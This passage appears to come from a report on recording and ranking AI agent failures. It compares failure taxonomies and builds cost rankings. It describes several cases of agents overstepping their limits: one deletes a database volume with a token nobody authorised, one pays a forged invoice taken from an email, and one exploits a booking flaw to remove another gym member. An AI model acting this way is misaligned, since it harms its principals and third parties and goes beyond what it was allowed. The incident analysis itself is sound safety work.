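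Language models can label far more cases, but they have similar problems. MAST's automatic labeller matched experts with 94% accuracy, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.77. In *Ask Your Advisor*, exact agreement on the main label was 87.5%. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, compared several models as judges and found that they could disagree about detailed causes even when given the same inputs and definitions. A firm that labels its failures automatically should therefore keep the same judge model from month to month, because a change of judge could look like a change in the agent.

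Before counting anything, two people at the firm can separately label the same thirty failures. If they keep confusing two categories, they should rewrite the definitions or merge the categories.

### One incident under five taxonomies

The PocketOS deletion is a good test because so much is known about its causes. Wang and colleagues use it as an example of "no timely intervention". The other labels here follow from applying the published definitions:

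| Taxonomy | Labels that fit | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| MANDATE | Acting without asking, work outside the task | The token's broad permissions, the instant deletion |
| MAST | Not asking for clarification, incomplete verification | The same |
| OWASP | Identity and privilege abuse, possibly tool misuse | The instant deletion, the location of the backups |
| Microsoft's seven additions | None | The whole incident |
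| Wang and colleagues | No timely intervention, possibly overextended authority | Why the agent decided to delete anything |

MANDATE, MAST and Wang and colleagues' taxonomy largely agree, since their labels all describe a moment when the agent should have stopped and asked a person to decide. That agreement is useful, but it should not be counted as three independent findings, because the labels describe the same failure to ask.

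The overlap between OWASP's "tool misuse" and "privilege abuse" labels is more awkward. Tool misuse requires the agent to stay within its granted privileges, while privilege abuse requires it to misuse a credential. The token allowed the deletion, but nobody had given it to the agent for this job. The choice depends on whether "granted" refers to what the token permitted or what PocketOS wanted, and two careful people classifying the incident could disagree. "Rogue agents" also fits, but it is the least useful label for an engineer.

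Microsoft's seven additions don't fit because there was no attacker. Six involve someone manipulating the agent or its components, and the seventh is about disclosing how the agent works.

Some of the causes have no good label in the table, such as Railway's API deleting the volume immediately and the ordinary backups being stored in that same volume. Wang and colleagues have a mode called "no effective repair", but it doesn't fit well because Railway eventually restored the data. Someone who counted only labels would make the agent ask more questions and perhaps replace the token, but would leave the backups in the same volume as the data. It is therefore better to ask what would have happened without each cause than to rely on labels.

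### Recording each failure

A better approach is to record the facts in separate fields first and add labels afterwards. A detailed record can be sorted under any taxonomy later, but nobody can recover the details from a label. Five fields cover most of what a firm needs:

| Field | PocketOS | Forged invoice | Gym booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | The agent found a token and deleted a volume | The agent took an account number from an email and paid it | The agent exploited a flaw in the gym's software |
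| Authority breached | Nobody had approved the deletion or this use of the token | The manager meant known suppliers only, but hadn't said so | A request for a class didn't cover removing someone else |
| Party trusted | No outsider, only an untested assumption | The sender of the email | None known |
| Harm | Two days without current data, later restored | £1,400 | Another member's place on a waiting list |
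| Detectability | The founder noticed within ten minutes | Hidden until the real supplier asks for its money | The user knew, but perhaps not the person removed |

The harm field should name who was harmed, since it often isn't the principal. It should also separate what happened from what could have happened, so that a near miss with a £20,000 payment isn't counted as a loss. Wang and colleagues would add how many actions the agent took after the last human input, whether there was a checkpoint and whether anyone could undo the result. All three are easy to copy from a log but very hard to reconstruct from a news report.

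If the evidence doesn't settle a field, the right entry is "unknown". In Kumar and colleagues' registry, the sources give no information on how safety controls performed in 390 of the 487 records. Treating those blanks as missing controls would have made most of the agents look unprotected. If people could reasonably dispute an entry, the firm can count it both ways. Kumar and colleagues did this for records in which it was debatable whether the agent itself had acted. The share with realised harm ranged from 27% to 42% depending on how they assigned the disputed cases, and reporting that range is more honest than reporting only the single figure of 33%.

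### Ranking by frequency, severity and visibility

The three quantities for a ranking are how often a failure happens, how much it costs, and how likely the firm is to catch it in time. Multiplying the yearly number of failures by the cost of each and by the chance of *not* catching it gives an expected yearly cost. With invented figures for the invoice agent:

| Failure | Times a year | Cost if not caught | Chance of not catching it | Expected yearly cost |
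|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Asks a needless question | 100 | £2 | 100% | £200 |
| Pays an invoice twice | 4 | £400 | 25% | £400 |
| Pays a fraudster | 0.2 | £5,000 | 90% | £900 |

Fraud happens only once in five years but ranks first, mainly because each case is expensive and hard to catch. Needless questions rank last, even though they would make up most of the complaints.

The least reliable estimate in the ranking is nearly always the frequency of the rare failure, and an error there can change the order. If the agent pays a fraudster once in twenty years, the expected cost falls to £225 and double payments move to the top. The manager can estimate this frequency without waiting years for data, by testing how often a copy of the agent pays forged invoices and estimating how many forged invoices the firm receives. If the firm notices only one in five failures of some kind, it should multiply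 the recorded frequency by five before ranking.

Average cost also doesn't show whether a firm could survive the loss. A 1% yearly chance of losing £100,000 has an expected cost of £1,000 a year, about the same as the fraud in the table, but losing £100,000 could close a small business. Such failures belong at the top of the list regardless of their average cost.

Many organisations rate failures from 1 to 5 on each factor instead of estimating losses in money, then multiply the scores. A failure that scores 4 for frequency, 2 for severity and 2 for being hard to notice gets 16, and so does one that scores 1, 4 and 4. But a severity of 4 might represent a loss a hundred times larger than a severity of 2, and then the two failures would be far from equal. Scores are good enough for a rough first sort, but less reliable for choosing between two expensive repairs.

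Published severity scores need even more caution, because many are only their authors' judgements. Syed and colleagues rate twelve examples of agent failures, five as critical and seven as high, but describe the ratings as illustrative assessments, not validated risk scores. The ratings assume a typical high-stakes setting. One failure rated high, an agent deleting active files because their names match "old", might do little harm to a firm with hourly backups. The criteria also include how easily someone could detect the failure before it did harm, so multiplying the ratings by a separate visibility score would count detectability twice.

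Users' ratings can understate how serious a failure was. One participant in Mittal and colleagues' survey threw away the agent's changes and redid the fix by hand, but called the failure only "slightly serious". Surveys of users also leave out anyone else the agent harmed, such as the gym member who lost a place. Hours of work and money lost are better measures when available, and a firm can usually get them from its own records.

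How long a repair takes also matters. Restricting the bank connection to accounts on the supplier list might take an afternoon, and it would block payment of the forged invoice however often such emails arrive. The manager can make that repair before ranking the others.
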